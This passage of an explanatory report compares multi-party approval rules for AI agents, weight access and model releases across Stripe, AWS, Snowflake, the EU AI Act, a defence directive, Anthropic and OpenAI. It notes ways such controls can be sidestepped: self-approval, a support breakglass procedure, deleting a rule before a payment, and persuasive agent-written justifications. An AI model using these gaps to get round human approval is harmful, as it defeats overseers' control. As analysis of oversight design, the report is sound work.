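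Stripe treats an agent's key as "an independent actor", separate from the account's administrator. On an account with one team member, that person can therefore approve requests from their own agent, but no other kind of two-party rule is available. This still helps a sole trader because the agent has to stop and ask. But if the trader tells the agent to pay the wrong supplier, no one else has to approve the payment.

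The program using the agent's key can also attach a justification for the reviewer to read. This justification carries the same risk that Kodathala and colleagues found in descriptions written by the proposing agent.

### Changes to agents, access to weights and release decisions

A company may also want several approvals before it changes an agent, because one change can affect thousands of later actions. AWS gives non-binding advice on this in *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*. For high-risk changes, such as giving an agent more autonomy, switching its model or altering its guardrails, it recommends an automated validation followed by approvals from at least a technical lead and a business owner. This resembles the required set for the supplier payment, with two people judging different questions and a program that can block the change.

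AWS recommends running automated validation first, so that people don't spend time on changes that fail it. If an approver doesn't respond, a request for a higher-risk change should go to a backup approver, while a low-risk change may be approved automatically. It is not clear when automatic approval would apply, because under the same guidance low-risk changes need only automated validation, so no approver would have to respond.

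AI developers use similar rules to protect a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that its security measures for its more capable models included two-party authorisation for access to weights. In the announcement, Anthropic did not identify the second party or describe an emergency procedure. It also did not say whether an engineer's agent that requests access and the engineer who approves it count as two parties, which matters more as agents do more of the company's work.

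AI companies differ on whether releasing a model requires more than one person's agreement. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer made the final decision together. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gave the decision to the chief executive or a designee. An internal safety advisory group made recommendations, but management could decide without it. The board could reverse the decision afterwards.

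OpenAI's advisory group was consulted but had no veto. The board's power was more substantial because OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though by then people may already have used the model to do harm. Both documents date from 2025, and companies often revise such policies, so these documents are not a reliable guide to who must approve a release today.

### How the rules compare

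The following table gives each rule's answers to the five questions. "Unspecified" means that the text or announcement discussed above leaves the matter open.

| Rule | Trigger | Who must approve | Must they be different people? | If someone doesn't answer | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Acting on a remote biometric identification | At least two qualified people (threshold) | Yes, but one may be the operator | No action without two confirmations | None, but a law can exempt some police and border uses |
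| Directive 3000.09 | Developing or fielding certain autonomous weapons | Three named officials (full concurrence) | Yes, they hold separate offices | No approval | Deputy secretary of defense |
| AWS approval teams | Operations that AWS protects | A set number of team members, such as three of five (threshold) | Yes, but whether the requester may be one is unspecified | Counts as a rejection | Unspecified |
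| Snowflake | Chosen security and data settings | Two by default, with no earlier rejection (threshold with vetoes) | Yes, but the requester counts by default | Request expires, by default after 3 days | Snowflake's support staff |
| Stripe | Chosen payment and account actions | One reviewer (one second person) | Yes, the requester can't approve | Request expires after 14 days | Unspecified |
| AWS advice on agents | High-risk changes to an agent | Automated validation, technical lead and business owner (full concurrence) | Unspecified | Goes to a backup | Unspecified |
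| Anthropic, weights (2025) | Access to model weights | Two parties | Yes | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Anthropic, releases (2025) | Releasing a model | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer (full concurrence) | Yes, they hold separate offices | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| OpenAI, releases (2025) | Releasing a model | Chief executive or designee (one person) | Not applicable | Management can decide without its advisers | Board can reverse the decision |

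The three rules that require everyone's agreement all govern a system or a change to one. For individual actions, the other rules accept a threshold of approvals or the approval of one other person, probably because waiting for an absent approver is less practical. A review of a new weapon can wait for an under secretary to return from a trip, but a customer may not be willing to wait two weeks for a refund. An AWS team that requires three approvals out of five can still approve an operation when two members are away.

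Snowflake's threshold is a poor fit for approvers with different jobs. Suppose a customer lists a network specialist, a data specialist and a lawyer as approvers for a change to data retention. With the default minimum of two, the specialists can approve the change before the lawyer sees it, although only the lawyer would know that the company has to keep the records for a court case. Snowflake allows an operation to appear in only one rule per policy, so the customer can't require the lawyer and either specialist. The customer can instead require all three approvals or make the lawyer the only listed approver.

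The rules for individual actions that cover unanswered requests all block the action. The rules are less consistent about whether the approver must be independent of the person behind the request. The AI Act allows the operator to be one of the two people, Snowflake counts the requester by default, and Stripe lets a sole administrator approve requests from their own agent. GitHub is stricter than all three because it doesn't count approval from the person who gave Copilot its task.

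Many overrides are outside the list of approvers, so the company has to look for them. Under Snowflake's *breakglass* procedure, a customer can open a formal support ticket asking Snowflake's staff to step in if all the approvers are unavailable or a security incident can't wait. Snowflake does not describe how the staff confirm who is asking. An attacker who convinced them could bypass the customer's two approvers, however careful those approvers were.

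Permission to edit a rule can also amount to an override. Stripe lets administrators require approval for changes to approval rules, but this is not one of its defaults for agents. Unless a company adds such a rule, one administrator could delete the rule for outbound payments, let the agent pay the €240,000 and then restore the rule. Stripe would record the deletion in the account's security history, but somebody might notice it only after the payment.

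### Published evidence of effect

None of these organisations appears to have published how many harmful actions its multi-party rule has stopped. Snowflake claims its product defends against ransomware because an attacker would have to take over several administrators' accounts instead of one. The reasoning is sound as long as the accounts are hard to take over together, but Snowflake gives no figures from customers.

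There can't be evidence of compliance with Article 14(5) from before its start date. Directive 3000.09 has required senior review since 2012, but a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. In 2023 it was still unclear whether any had. Proposed weapons may not have met the criteria for review, which would mean that nobody had yet tested the rule. Or the department may have waived the review, which would mean that the waiver had replaced the rule.

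Better evidence may come from Congress's reporting requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must send the defence committees a report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons every year until the end of 2029. The committees should be able to use these reports and the waiver notices to compare how often the three officials approved a weapon with how often the deputy secretary bypassed them. The public will see these figures only if the committees or the department release them.

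Companies that use the commercial products could collect evidence sooner. Snowflake's logs record who requested each action and who approved or rejected it, and Stripe sends a notification when a reviewer denies a request. A company could count rejected requests from these records, then investigate how many would have caused harm. It would also have to look for harmful actions that reviewers approved, because a log doesn't distinguish those from other approvals.
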